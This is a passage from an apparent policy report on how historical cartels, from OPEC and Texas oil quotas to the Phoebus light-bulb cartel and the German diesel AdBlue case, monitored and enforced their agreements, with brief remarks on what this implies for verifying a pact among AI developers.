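In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia kept prices up by cutting its own output while other members sold more than they had agreed or undercut the official price. Saudi production fell from a peak of 10.3 million barrels a day in 1981 to 2 million in June 1985. According to Demott, the country's annual oil revenue fell from $100 billion to $37 billion over four years. OPEC was then producing about 14.5 million barrels a day, below its ceiling of 16 million, so a check on total output would have shown no violation.

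Yamani threatened a price war in September 1985, according to knak.jp's *OPEC Chronology*. Saudi Arabia then stopped defending the official price and raised its output. In December, OPEC gave up controlling prices and production. Almost every member had breached or ignored OPEC's earlier resolutions over the previous six months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *OPEC Drops Its Effort to Control Prices, Output*. By July 1986, OPEC was producing more than 19.5 million barrels a day, and oil had fallen from nearly $30 a barrel to around $10.

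A rough calculation helps explain why Saudi Arabia was finally willing to risk a price war. At 2 million barrels a day and $28 a barrel, the official price of its best crude, it took in about $56 million a day. At 4.35 million barrels a day, its quota under the abandoned agreement, it would take in the same amount at about $13 a barrel. At $18 a barrel, the target OPEC set when it returned to quotas in December 1986, that output would bring in $78 million a day. The calculation ignores production costs and the value of leaving oil in the ground, but it suggests that Saudi Arabia had little to lose from a price war by 1985, whereas it had more at stake during the years when it tolerated cheating.

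The price war brought members back to negotiations, but it didn't restore the old price or full cooperation. Iraq, which needed money for its war with Iran, refused to sign the new agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Accord May Prove Too Complex to Implement*. Cheating was only one cause of the collapse. OPEC's high prices had also encouraged production elsewhere, and its share of the West's oil had fallen from 63% in 1979 to 43%. Saudi Arabia was trying to win back customers from Britain and Mexico as well as from other OPEC members.

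The price war of March 2020 began with an open disagreement. Saudi Arabia wanted OPEC+ to make further production cuts because the pandemic was reducing demand, but Russia refused. Saudi Arabia then slashed its prices and raised its output to about 12 million barrels a day in April. Oil prices collapsed, and within about five weeks the group had agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day starting in May. It is hard to say how much the price war contributed to this agreement, since demand was falling so fast that producers were running out of places to store oil.

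In 1985 the worst offenders were widely known, and in 2020 everyone knew that Russia had refused to cut production. Neither price war was therefore a substitute for evidence, as it would be in a trigger strategy, where members rely on a general price war because they can't tell who cheated. OPEC lacked a penalty it was willing to use for ordinary violations. A price war costs Saudi Arabia too much to be a credible response when another member exceeds its quota by 5%.

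### Making up for past overproduction

In June 2020, OPEC+ introduced a compensation scheme for these smaller violations. Members that had exceeded their quotas in May and June were to make extra cuts between July and September. The group repeatedly extended the deadline. In 2024, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia published schedules for making up what they had overproduced since January. They were to finish by September 2025, but OPEC+ later moved this deadline to June 2026.

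Such a scheme is a weak deterrent even when members fully comply. Suppose, with invented figures, that prices stay constant and a country sells an extra million barrels at a profit of $50 each, then cuts its output by the same amount a year later. It gains $50 million now and gives up $50 million next year, which is worth $45 million today if its discount factor is 0.9, so it comes out $5 million ahead. If it expects only a 50% chance of having to make the cut, its expected gain rises to $27.5 million. The scheme only requires members to offset excess output later, whereas the steel cartel of 1926 charged them $4 for every excess ton.

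Kazakhstan's overproduction shows how little pressure the scheme exerted. In 2025, a group led by the US company Chevron expanded the Tengiz oil field, which raised the country's output to about 1.8 million barrels a day, above its quota of about 1.5 million. The energy minister said Kazakhstan would put its national interests first. From May 2025, OPEC+ raised quotas faster than it had planned, which some observers interpreted as punishment for Kazakhstan and Iraq. If so, the punishment was poorly targeted, because lower prices also hurt the members that had complied, and higher quotas made some of the overproduction legitimate.

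### Whether OPEC restrains output at all

Compliance figures alone don't show whether quotas restrain output, because a member can exceed its quota and still produce less than it would have without one, or comply with a quota that doesn't require it to produce any less. Colgan therefore looked for other signs of restraint. Countries' output grew at almost the same rate in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before. Across 42 oil-producing countries between 1980 and 2010, OPEC members extracted a smaller share of their reserves each year than other producers. But most of that difference disappeared once Colgan accounted for factors such as reserves per person and investment risk, and the remainder was not statistically significant.

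Colgan concludes that OPEC is mainly a political club whose reputation as a cartel brings its members prestige. On this view, quotas may follow production. The Cato Institute cites a case study which found that Venezuela's long-run output determined its quota, not the reverse.

Michael Levi, then an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Colgan had gone too far. In their exchange *Does OPEC Matter?*, the two disagree about how to interpret an estimate that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 1.6 million barrels a day less than expected in 2009. Colgan considers this small, at 2% of the world market, and possibly a statistical accident. Levi replies that the underlying estimate averages several decades and could conceal larger effects in particular years. A poor investment climate might also result partly from OPEC membership, if a government that has decided to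 hold back production makes little effort to attract investors. Accounting for investment risk would then hide some of OPEC's effect.

Levi is right that Colgan's result falls well short of proving that OPEC has no effect, because the estimate's 95% range runs from no restraint to more than three times the restraint Colgan estimated. But if OPEC had imposed large, lasting cuts on most of its members, the effect should be clearer in the data.

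The case for Saudi restraint is somewhat stronger. Colgan's estimate for Saudi Arabia is more than twice as large as for the other members, though it also narrowly misses the usual standards of statistical significance. From 2003 to 2022, Saudi Arabia used an average of 84% of its production capacity, while OPEC's members other than Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE used 98.5%. The Cato Institute doubts that even the Saudis manage the market, because their output since 1993 has varied from month to month about as much as US output. However, a country that steadily held back a sixth of its capacity would show no unusual variation. The evidence best fits a group in which Saudi Arabia and perhaps a few of its neighbors hold back oil, while most others produce nearly all they can.

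### Baselines and departures in 2026

The UAE had spent years investing in new capacity and asking for a higher quota. It left OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, 2026, two months into the US-Israeli war with Iran, and by September it was producing 15% more than in February. Leaving doesn't explain all of the increase. One analyst told Reuters that the main reason was the UAE's willingness to take risks to restart its exports earlier than its neighbors did. Most of the other Gulf producers were pumping less than their quotas because of the war, so their 2026 figures are weak evidence of their willingness to comply.

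The remaining members had hoped to settle the argument over baselines with OPEC's first independent review of production capacity. A US consulting firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, spent two years on the review, and OPEC+ planned to use the results to set quotas for 2027. Iraq rejected the review's estimate of its capacity, 4.9 million barrels a day. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that at a meeting on November 29, 2026, the group kept its existing targets for the first quarter of 2027 and postponed the decision on new ones until June. The group's statement omitted members' quotas, which earlier statements had listed.

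Iraq had already been seeking a larger quota than the review could justify. Its deputy prime minister for energy said it wanted 5.9 million barrels a day, although it reportedly put its own capacity at 5.2 million. Xinhua's *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026) lists its December quota as 4.43 million. Kazakhstan reportedly considered its own capacity figure too low as well, though Kemelova's *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* (2026) quotes the energy ministry's denial. Russia, by contrast, could lose part of its quota if the assessment reflected its wartime output. AI developers would have similar reasons to dispute a baseline if a pact limited each of them to a percentage of its computing capacity.

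Saudi Arabia refused Iraq's request for a higher quota. Iraq then considered suspending its OPEC membership or leaving, according to three people cited in Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026). Iraq's oil ministry denied this and called its objection to the review "purely technical", Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026) reported the same day.

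Members can leave OPEC, which limits how harshly it can punish them. A penalty that outweighed the benefits of membership would drive Iraq out, as quota disputes drove out Angola in 2024 and the UAE in 2026. Each departure also makes the remaining members' cuts less effective. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude production could fall from 35% to 31%, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026), and Iraq is now OPEC's second-largest producer.

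## Cartels that governments supervised

OPEC's members are sovereign states, so no higher authority can inspect their wells or fine them. Companies are subject to governments, and in the twentieth century several governments let producers restrain competition openly. Some governments only made the agreements legal, while others also checked records, stopped shipments and prosecuted producers who cheated.

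### Texas oil and the shipment certificate

Under the American rule of capture, landowners own any oil their wells produce, including oil that flowed from under a neighbor's land. Everyone above a shared reservoir therefore has a reason to pump quickly. The East Texas field, discovered in 1930, originally held at least a quarter of US oil reserves, and thousands of owners drilled into it.

The Railroad Commission of Texas, a state agency that had regulated oil production since 1919, tried to limit production with allowables, which capped each well's output. *Stabilization*, a review of the Texas quotas in 1932, traces them to a voluntary scheme of 1927. The commission's authority was weak. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, a court ruled that the agency could prevent physical waste but could not limit output to support prices.

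In August 1931, the governor of Texas shut every well in the East Texas field and sent in the National Guard. The wells reopened in September with a limit of 400,000 barrels a day for the field and 225 per well. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* describes how this failed. The limit per well was the same however much a well could produce, so owners of the best wells had the most to gain by exceeding it. They sold the excess, known as "hot oil", across state lines, and many of the Railroad Commission's investigators took bribes to ignore it. In February 1932, a federal judge ruled against the governor's use of martial law, and the troops could no longer enforce the quotas. Operators met inspectors with shotguns, and during 1932 courts issued injunctions blocking all 19 of the Railroad Commission's quota orders.

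That November, the legislature let the commission match output to market demand. The commission then based its quotas on each well's potential, acreage and field pressure, but some producers still ignored the quotas or won injunctions against them. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, saboteurs dynamited one pipeline three times in March 1933, and by May crude had fallen to 4 cents a barrel.

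Congress let the President ban interstate shipments of hot oil in June 1933. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in January 1935 because Congress had left the policy entirely to the President. Within seven weeks, Congress passed the Connally Act, which imposed the ban itself. The Senate Finance Committee's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937) contains the text of the act and testimony from the officials who ran it. In East Texas it worked as follows:

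1. The state set the allowables.
2. A company that wanted to ship oil or gasoline out of the state applied to a federal tender board in the town of Kilgore for a certificate, showing that the oil was legal.
3. Federal staff checked the application and had it ready for the board within 24 hours. They also inspected wells jointly with the state, according to the National Archives.
4. Railroads and other carriers could refuse uncertified oil without being liable for damages. A carrier that relied on an apparently valid certificate was safe from prosecution.
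5. Anyone who knowingly shipped hot oil risked a $2,000 fine, six months in prison and the loss of the oil.

The field had about 22,000 wells, each producing about 20 barrels a day on average. Watching them all had proved impossible, but the oil was worth little unless it could leave the field. Texas also seized hot oil and auctioned it. One batch of 156,000 barrels brought the state $156,000.

The federal program employed 78 people, 60 of them in the field. In its 1936 fiscal year, the government received applications to ship 225 million barrels and withheld approval for about 1% of that oil. Checking cost about a tenth of a cent per barrel, when crude sold for over a dollar. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, warned that the 1% did not measure how much hot oil companies would ship without the checks, since they seldom applied unless they expected approval.

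The timing is better evidence that the certificates worked. Officials received hundreds of complaints about gasoline price wars in the summer of 1934, but the complaints dwindled after the first tender board opened that October. Ernest Thompson of the Railroad Commission testified in 1937 that hot oil had "just about disappeared". The change from 1933 was too large to dismiss, even though these witnesses wanted Congress to renew the act and the government had still brought 98 criminal cases in the previous fiscal year.

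Certificates could not reveal every kind of cheating. A slanted well, for example, can take oil from under a neighbor's land while its owner's paperwork looks correct. In 1962, after recurring rumors of violations in East Texas, the Railroad Commission considered ordering inclination surveys there, according to its *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*. These surveys show whether a well runs at an angle.

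### The codes of the National Recovery Administration

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which first banned hot oil, also let industries write "codes of fair competition". Once the President approved a code, the antitrust laws no longer applied to conduct that complied with it. The National Recovery Administration (NRA) oversaw most of the codes, and a code authority, usually drawn from the industry, ran each one.

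Many codes gave these authorities the data that a cartel needs. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) summarizes figures that the economist Jason Taylor compiled for about 60 industries. About 89% of the codes provided for monitoring, 34% required firms to file or announce price changes, and 11% set production quotas.

Breaking a code was a federal offense, punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each day the violation continued. The NRA could also withdraw the Blue Eagle, an emblem it urged shoppers to look for. But a firm could not sue a rival for breaking a code, so it depended on officials to act. Officials could not police hundreds of industries and seldom prosecuted, and by 1934 violations were widespread.

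The petroleum code, which Ickes administered separately, shows how cheating spread. From September 1933, the government divided national oil production among the states, and crude rose to $1 a barrel. At that price, gasoline would normally have sold for about 5.4 cents a gallon at the refinery. Gasoline made from hot oil, which was produced in excess of quotas, sold for half a cent to a cent less than legal gasoline. Distributors that bought it cut their prices to win customers, which set off price wars across the Midwest. Ickes suspected that some oil companies called for quotas in public while buying hot oil themselves.

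The government then encouraged large oil companies to buy up the surplus. In December 1933, about 27 of them drew up a $10 million plan to do so, but official approval took so long that they never carried it out. They tried a simpler version in July and August 1934, under contracts that required refiners to use only legal crude. Other refiners kept making gasoline from illegal crude, which offset the purchases. People in the industry said the companies were trying to "buy the ocean". Roche and BASF later had a far easier task in vitamin B2, where they bought out a single small outsider.

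On May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court struck down the code system in a case against a Brooklyn poultry business. Two of the charges concerned false or missing reports of prices and sales. The petroleum code ended too, but crude stayed at $1 and rose to $1.15 the following January. Demand was growing, so the certificates can't fully explain the price, but it clearly didn't depend on the code. The codes had an antitrust exemption, which AI developers might also need for some pacts, but it didn't make firms comply.

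### Coffee and the customs officer

The International Coffee Agreement left some of the policing to buyers. From 1963 to 1989, it gave each exporting member an annual quota, which covered only exports to importing members, as Coggins explains. The importers' governments thus helped keep prices up for their own consumers. The US government had a political reason to do so, since it feared that a collapse in coffee incomes would destabilize Latin America during the Cold War.

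Every shipment from a member needed a certificate of origin. According to a 1965 Senate Finance Committee report, the US government wanted to enforce this with powers to refuse members' coffee that had no certificate, require certificates for coffee leaving the United States, and in some circumstances limit imports from non-members. The certificates also gave the International Coffee Organization, which ran the agreement, its own record of exports to compare with the quotas.

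Stamps later let officials count a country's exports against its quota. The International Coffee Organization's *Glossary of Terms Used* explains that a certificate was valid only if it carried stamps matching the net weight of the coffee. If a country received stamps for a million bags (an invented figure) and used them all, customs officers in member countries would turn away its next shipment, whatever its government reported about production. The quota could therefore be enforced without proving that the country had cheated or persuading it to pay a fine.

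The agreement's weak point was coffee sold to non-members. An exporter with more coffee than stamps could sell the surplus to a non-member at a discount. If coffee cost 140 cents a pound in member countries and 90 cents elsewhere, a trader could gain up to 50 cents a pound by smuggling the cheaper coffee into a member country with false papers. Under the 1976 agreement (Tractatenblad, 1976), exporting members promised not to let coffee be sold to non-members on better terms than members got. This promise was harder to police than the quotas because the buyers who benefited had no duty to report anything.

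Spare stamps also had to be controlled, since one could cover a bag above the quota. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 678/87* (1987) included rules on returning unused stamps and marking bags. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation (EEC)*, importing countries agreed to require certificates when no quotas were in force, although the agreement did not oblige them to. This kept the record of trade intact for when quotas returned.

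In 1989, the members of the coffee agreement could not agree on new quotas and suspended the system, and prices fell sharply. Customs checks could stop uncertified coffee but not settle how much each country could sell. Coggins describes similar agreements for cocoa, sugar, rubber and tin as modest successes at best. Those agreements also included importing countries, so buyers' cooperation was not enough to make an agreement work.

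### What Finnish firms wrote when cartels were legal

Finland intervened less. Its first competition law, passed in 1958, created a register to collect information on cartels and outlawed only bidding rings. By 1962, officials had sent out 9,539 inquiries and registered 310 cartels. They registered 898 in total before cartels became illegal in 1993.

The state recorded these agreements but did little to enforce them. Officials whom Hyytinen and colleagues interviewed could recall only one lawsuit over a cartel contract. The court awarded damages in the early 1980s, and the legislature responded by making penalties in such contracts void from 1988. In many contracts, firms agreed to settle disputes through private arbitration instead, sometimes through the Finnish Chamber of Commerce. Arbitration was confidential, so nobody knows how often firms used it.

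For 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels, Hyytinen and colleagues recorded which clauses the members had written. The table covers the three main types.

| Clause | Quota cartels (19) | Price cartels (45) | Market-sharing cartels (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members monitor each other | 63% | 20% | 12% |
| Response to a breach, such as compensation | 53% | 2% | 0% |
| Fines | 47% | 9% | 6% |
| Expulsion | 16% | 49% | 9% |
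| Procedure for disputes | 89% | 33% | 76% |

The plywood cartel had one of the stricter arrangements. Members reported their sales, deliveries and production twice a month, and a certified auditor had to confirm the figures twice a year. In the glass cartel, a committee could order a plant to cut production or close temporarily, with compensation. Fines were usually a percentage of sales or a similar measure.

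These differences fit the theory that members need reports and payments when they can't see each other's prices or sales. Firms that divide a market need less monitoring, because they can easily notice a rival selling a product it has given up. In one such agreement, a maker of plywood boxes stopped production and promised to stay out of the business for 15 years. It also agreed not to sell its machinery, let anyone else use it, or share its know-how with domestic competitors. In return, the remaining producer paid it a royalty on sales of the boxes. Just over half of Finland's registered manufacturing cartels relied only on dividing markets or products.

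The contracts show what firms promised, which may differ from what they did. A cartel without a monitoring clause could still have exchanged figures informally. Most of the 108 cartels were also the first to register in their industries, when the law was most lenient.

Austrian courts, by contrast, did enforce registered cartel contracts. Almost three quarters of the 80 agreements studied in *Registered cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2017) specified a punishment for violations, whereas 15% of the Finnish contracts included fines. Firms may be more willing to write penalties into a contract when they can collect them, although the two studies classified clauses differently.

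### Who could see and who could punish

| Agreement | Who held the data | Who could punish | Did buyers and carriers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil after 1935 | State and federal officials | State and federal courts | Carriers had legal protection if they refused uncertified oil |
| NRA codes | Mostly industry-run code authorities | Federal officials, who seldom did | Some shoppers favored the Blue Eagle, but many buyers took the discounts |
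| Coffee agreement | An international organization | Importing countries, by refusing shipments | Member governments did, but non-members didn't |
| Finnish cartels | Members and their auditors | Members and arbitrators | They had no formal role |

In Texas, legal permission to limit output and force were not enough until officials controlled how oil reached the market. The troops of 1931 had to enforce the quotas by stopping well owners from pumping, while the certificates of 1935 made oil pumped above quota hard to sell. The NRA also had legal powers, but it was trying to police wages, prices and trading terms across a vast number of separate transactions. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because oil and coffee were also bulky goods that passed through a limited number of pipelines, railroads and ports.

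### What supervision cost the public

A state that helps producers police an agreement also has to decide whether the agreement deserves its help. Austria's review of cartels was weak. Firms had to give an economic justification for a cartel, but Fink and colleagues report that the cartel court never rejected a cartel for lacking one. The court relied on advice from a committee run by the chambers of commerce and labor. The labor chamber was supposed to represent consumers as well as workers, but it often accepted cartels as part of wider bargains. A related body approved price increases when costs rose but had no procedure for lowering prices when costs fell, so cement producers' margins grew in the 1980s as energy became cheaper.

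Two heads of Finland's competition authority later wrote that cartel members, at least, had come to see registration as a sign that their agreements were acceptable. Hyytinen and colleagues found that industries more likely to have a cartel had higher margins between price and cost. This suggests that the registered agreements harmed customers, though it doesn't prove that the cartels caused the higher margins.

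In Texas, small and often inefficient producers captured the system. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* explains that the Railroad Commission won them over with generous exceptions to its rules, which led to thousands of marginal wells. If a quota moves 1,000 barrels a day from a well where each barrel costs 40 cents to produce to one where it costs $1, it wastes $600 a day. Libecap and Smith's *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001) concludes that such favors to high-cost firms reduced the cartel's total profit. Consumers paid for part of the waste, and Texas oil became less able to compete with imports.

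Defenders of the oil quotas replied that the quotas saved oil. Gas and water pressure push oil toward a well, and if producers pump too fast, the pressure drops and much of the oil stays in the ground. In 15 days of almost unrestricted pumping in the spring of 1933, the East Texas field produced 12 million barrels and its pressure fell by 65 pounds. Under the later controls, the field produced 526 million barrels over three and a half years before its pressure fell by about as much.

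That comparison overstates the benefit, because some of the pressure lost in a burst of pumping comes back. Thompson testified that it rose by 17 pounds during a 21-day shutdown. Officials disagreed about how much extra oil the controls would yield. Ickes cited an increase of at least 30%, while Thompson expected the total to double from 2 billion barrels to 4 billion. Even the lower figure meant about 600 million more barrels, which no single owner could have saved by pumping slowly while the neighbors drained the field.

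Conservation is a weaker justification for limiting the whole state's output to market demand. Thompson said that surplus oil would evaporate in storage tanks and that the commission never discussed price. Ickes added that low prices would close old wells that still held oil. Neither argument justifies drilling thousands of unnecessary new wells. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission says the limits kept prices considerably higher than a free market would have.

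Ickes told the senators that the retail price of gasoline before tax had risen by only 6% between March 1935 and December 1936. But crude had already risen from 25 cents or less to $1 a barrel during 1933, so his starting point left out most of the increase. He also noted that gasoline was cheaper than in the late 1920s, but Thompson acknowledged that this was partly due to better refining.

The Connally Act had two safeguards against outlasting its purpose. The President had to suspend the ban if it left too little oil to meet demand, and the act was due to expire in June 1937. Ickes told the committee that by then rising demand and the end of hot oil had largely solved the problem of unstable prices. He still asked Congress to make the act permanent, now mainly for conservation. The state quota system it supported lasted until 1972.

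## Agreements that held back technology

Oil and coffee producers agreed on how much to sell, whereas AI developers would be agreeing on what their models may do or how soon a better one may appear. Few known cartels have tried to control anything similar. The closest cases involve light bulbs, smog controls on American cars and exhaust cleaning on German diesels. In each, the companies held back, or were accused of holding back, improvements that customers or the public wanted, so the cases can't settle whether holding back something dangerous would be worthwhile. They do show how rivals kept track of each other's engineering.

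### The 1,000-hour light bulb

Phoebus was an international cartel of light-bulb makers in the 1920s and 1930s. Today I Found Out's *The Great Light Bulb Conspiracy* describes how its members fixed prices, set production quotas with steep fines for exceeding them, and adopted a standard bulb life of 1,000 hours. A member that sold a longer-lasting bulb could have taken customers from the others, and everyone would then have sold fewer replacements.

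Each factory regularly sent samples to a central laboratory in Switzerland. A factory paid a fine if its bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard for their type, according to the historian Markus Krajewski, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014). The fine for short-lived bulbs also protected the cartel, because a member could otherwise have competed by selling brighter bulbs. A hotter filament gives more light for the same power but burns out sooner. Making a bulb that reliably failed after 1,000 hours "took some doing over a number of years," Krajewski remarks in EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History*.

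Testing worked as monitoring because the laboratory could burn as many bulbs as it needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliant bulbs last 1,000 hours on average with a standard deviation of 250. A single bulb that lasts 1,200 hours is weak evidence of cheating, since 21% of compliant bulbs last that long or longer. But the average of 25 bulbs has a standard deviation of only 50 hours, so compliant bulbs would average at least 1,200 hours in only about one test in 30,000. A seller in Stigler's model can't enlarge its sample this way, because it has a limited number of customers to lose. The test was also fairly quick, since 1,000 hours is about six weeks.

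Secrecy was less useful to a cheater here than in a price cartel. A secret discount is profitable if one large buyer knows about it, but a longer-lasting bulb wins household customers only if they learn about its longer life, and rivals can learn about it too. Factories supplied their own samples for testing and could have sent unusually short-lived ones, but any rival could have bought the same brand in a shop and tested it.

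At least one member found another way around the standard, by supplying bulbs designed for a higher voltage than the customer's supply. A bulb that runs below its design voltage burns cooler, and by a common engineering rule, a 5% drop in voltage roughly doubles its life. Such a bulb could pass a test at its rated voltage and still last far longer in a customer's home than the standard allowed. Phoebus's development department caught this through its regular report of voltage statistics, which gave the cartel a second check alongside its laboratory tests.

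Average bulb life fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,200 in 1933, according to Today I Found Out. Customers who used their lights as much as before would have needed 50% more bulbs. The 1933 average was still above the target.

Phoebus's defenders can reply that customers got more light per watt in return for shorter bulb life. Suppose a 1,000-hour bulb uses 60 watts and a 2,000-hour bulb needs 66 watts to give the same light. Over 2,000 hours, the customer buys either two short-lived bulbs and 120 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or one long-lived bulb and 132 kilowatt-hours. The short-lived bulbs are cheaper overall if a bulb costs less than the extra 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A life of 1,000 hours could therefore have been a sensible design.

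That argument justifies selling such bulbs, but not fining companies that sold longer-lasting ones. A rule meant to save electricity would have set a minimum amount of light per watt. The limit on bulb life also penalized any maker that found a way to make bulbs last longer without dimming them. And because the cartel kept bulb prices up while manufacturing costs fell, it made frequent replacement a worse bargain. A General Electric research project also suggests a commercial motive, since it aimed to shorten the life of flashlight bulbs so that owners would replace them about as often as the batteries.

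### Smog controls on American cars

The US government had encouraged car makers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported the Justice Department's claim that the companies had instead worked together to delay these devices, starting as far back as 1953. The department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, in January 1969 according to The Pop History Dig. Prosecutors listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but didn't sue them.

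According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government accused car manufacturers of eliminating competition in the research, development, manufacture and installation of pollution controls, and in buying patents from others. A 1955 cross-licensing agreement, under which the companies shared patents, was central to a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

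Cross-licensing can slow research without companies having to monitor each other's laboratories. Suppose a device costs $40 million to develop and would earn its inventor $100 million if no other company had it, but only $25 million if three rivals could use it too. The inventor would make $60 million in the first case and lose $15 million in the second, so a company that must share its patents has no reason to start the project. Cross-licensing can also spread a useful device faster once it exists, so it is hard to tell from the contract alone whether the members want to help or hinder progress.

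After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order that settles a case by agreement. The judge entered it on October 29, 1969, before any trial or findings of fact, and the Supreme Court affirmed it in March 1970. The companies paid no fines and admitted nothing. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. These terms suggest prosecutors thought shared technical information had helped the companies avoid getting ahead of each other.

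The settlement left open the main factual question, which was when the devices would have appeared if the companies had competed. The private case did not resolve it either. The plaintiffs in that case conceded that they weren't trying to prove any specific delay, and that the car makers had not conspired to keep outside firms from making the devices.

### Exhaust cleaning on German diesels

Many modern diesel cars use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to help turn poisonous nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

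On June 25, 2009, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometers, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary. For most manufacturers, this meant 8 to 10 liters. The three companies also signaled to each other that they would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

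Their engineers met regularly in what Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* calls "circles of five". They kept notes and exchanged the tank sizes, refill ranges and expected AdBlue consumption of different models, which showed each company what the others were planning. Daimler reported the contacts to the Commission in December 2015 and asked for immunity, and Volkswagen applied for leniency the following July. The public learned of the meetings from a 2017 Der Spiegel article, quoted in CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*.

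In July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided about €727 million by confessing first. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It treated the agreement as illegal by its object, and therefore did not have to show that anyone had carried it out. (The US per se rule similarly condemns some agreements without weighing their effects.)

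It is less clear whether the agreement changed any cars. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock presented BMW's argument that the talks were about places to refill AdBlue and that BMW's tanks were always well above the agreed size. Volkswagen said in a statement quoted by WhichCar that the tanks and ranges were two to three times larger than those discussed. The Commission accepted that actual tanks stayed much larger. It dated the end of the infringement to October 2014, when the companies confirmed that they couldn't agree on a uniform size.

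But a tank can be larger than the agreement called for and still too small to clean the exhaust properly. In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that tanks in European diesels ranged from 8 to 38 liters and averaged 16. They calculated that the average tank was 13 liters too small for the car to meet the legal limit on the road. At their estimate of €42 a liter, closing that gap would have cost about €546 a car. Buyers would also have lost trunk space that they valued at €231.

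The economists see three ways in which the companies could have reduced their expected penalties by falling short together:

- If authorities caught them, each would bear less of the blame.
- No compliant member would be losing sales to the others and have a reason to report them.
- A small tank would look less suspicious to regulators if rivals' tanks were small too.

The paper estimates that the harm from the extra pollution exceeded the benefits to companies and car buyers by €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows what the three companies would have done without the talks. On one set of assumptions, the whole industry would have complied with the limit. On another, manufacturers would have broken it anyway, and the talks only made the three companies' tanks even smaller. According to the paper, the fines were large enough to make up for the loss, but it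 uses a figure of €2.7 billion, which is close to what the fines would have been before reductions. The companies had to pay €875 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of the loss.

This agreement also needed less policing than Phoebus. A Phoebus member could cheat and win customers with a longer-lasting bulb, whereas a car maker that fitted a bigger tank raised its costs, reduced its cars' trunk space and gained mainly a lower risk of pollution penalties. The case is therefore weak evidence that engineers' meetings can hold back a company that could gain a commercial lead by cheating.

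### Technical cooperation that the Commission accepted

The Commission's competition department also told the companies which parts of their cooperation it saw no reason to investigate further. Its letter, *Case AT.40178* (European Commission, 2021), gives reasons for each part. The table covers six of these parts.

| What the companies did together | Why the department accepted it |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company programmed the dosing for its own models |
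| Focused joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could set stricter ones |
| Standardized the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent effect on cleaning |
| Discussed a refill network | The companies needed one, and could share demand data only as anonymous totals |
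| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | It was limited to influencing legislation |

Most of these reasons depend on whether a company could still do better than its rivals. A shared minimum was acceptable, but an understanding that nobody would exceed the legal minimum was not. The department was more permissive about lobbying than the American decree of 1969, which had barred carmakers from taking a joint position before regulators on emission standards.

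### Testing products and checking research

Outsiders can buy a light bulb and time how long it burns. A car's AdBlue tank is nearly as easy to check. PYMNTS's *Germany BMW reassures staffa on cartel allegations* relays a report that BMW's lawyers thought regulators only needed to remove a few screws to see that the tanks differed. But when a company decides not to do research, outsiders have nothing to test. A device may also be missing for innocent reasons, such as the problem being too hard or the solution too expensive.

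The Commission met this difficulty in the diesel case. It had also accused the three companies of delaying particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped the charge because it had too little evidence. The companies may have been innocent, but if they weren't, an agreement about timing left much weaker evidence than one that specified a tank size.

Members of a research agreement have the same trouble checking on each other. They may discover a hidden project only when the product appears, and by then the cheater has its lead. In the earlier example of a firm with a discount factor of 0.8, cheating was profitable if it stayed hidden for three periods or more. If each period is a year, a three-year research project is long enough for cheating to be profitable. An agreement that restricted only the release of AI models would be easier to check, much as Phoebus's standard was.

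Product tests can mislead too. Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal revealed software that recognized laboratory tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators could measure a car's AdBlue tank, but they couldn't easily tell how much AdBlue the car needed, because that depended on the manufacturer's private engine settings.

These limits make insiders' evidence more important. The Commission could date the diesel agreement to a single meeting because the engineers had written down what they discussed and Daimler had confessed. A research agreement with no written record and no member willing to confess might never be discovered, so the three known cases are weak evidence of how often such agreements succeed.

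## How authorities uncover secret cartels

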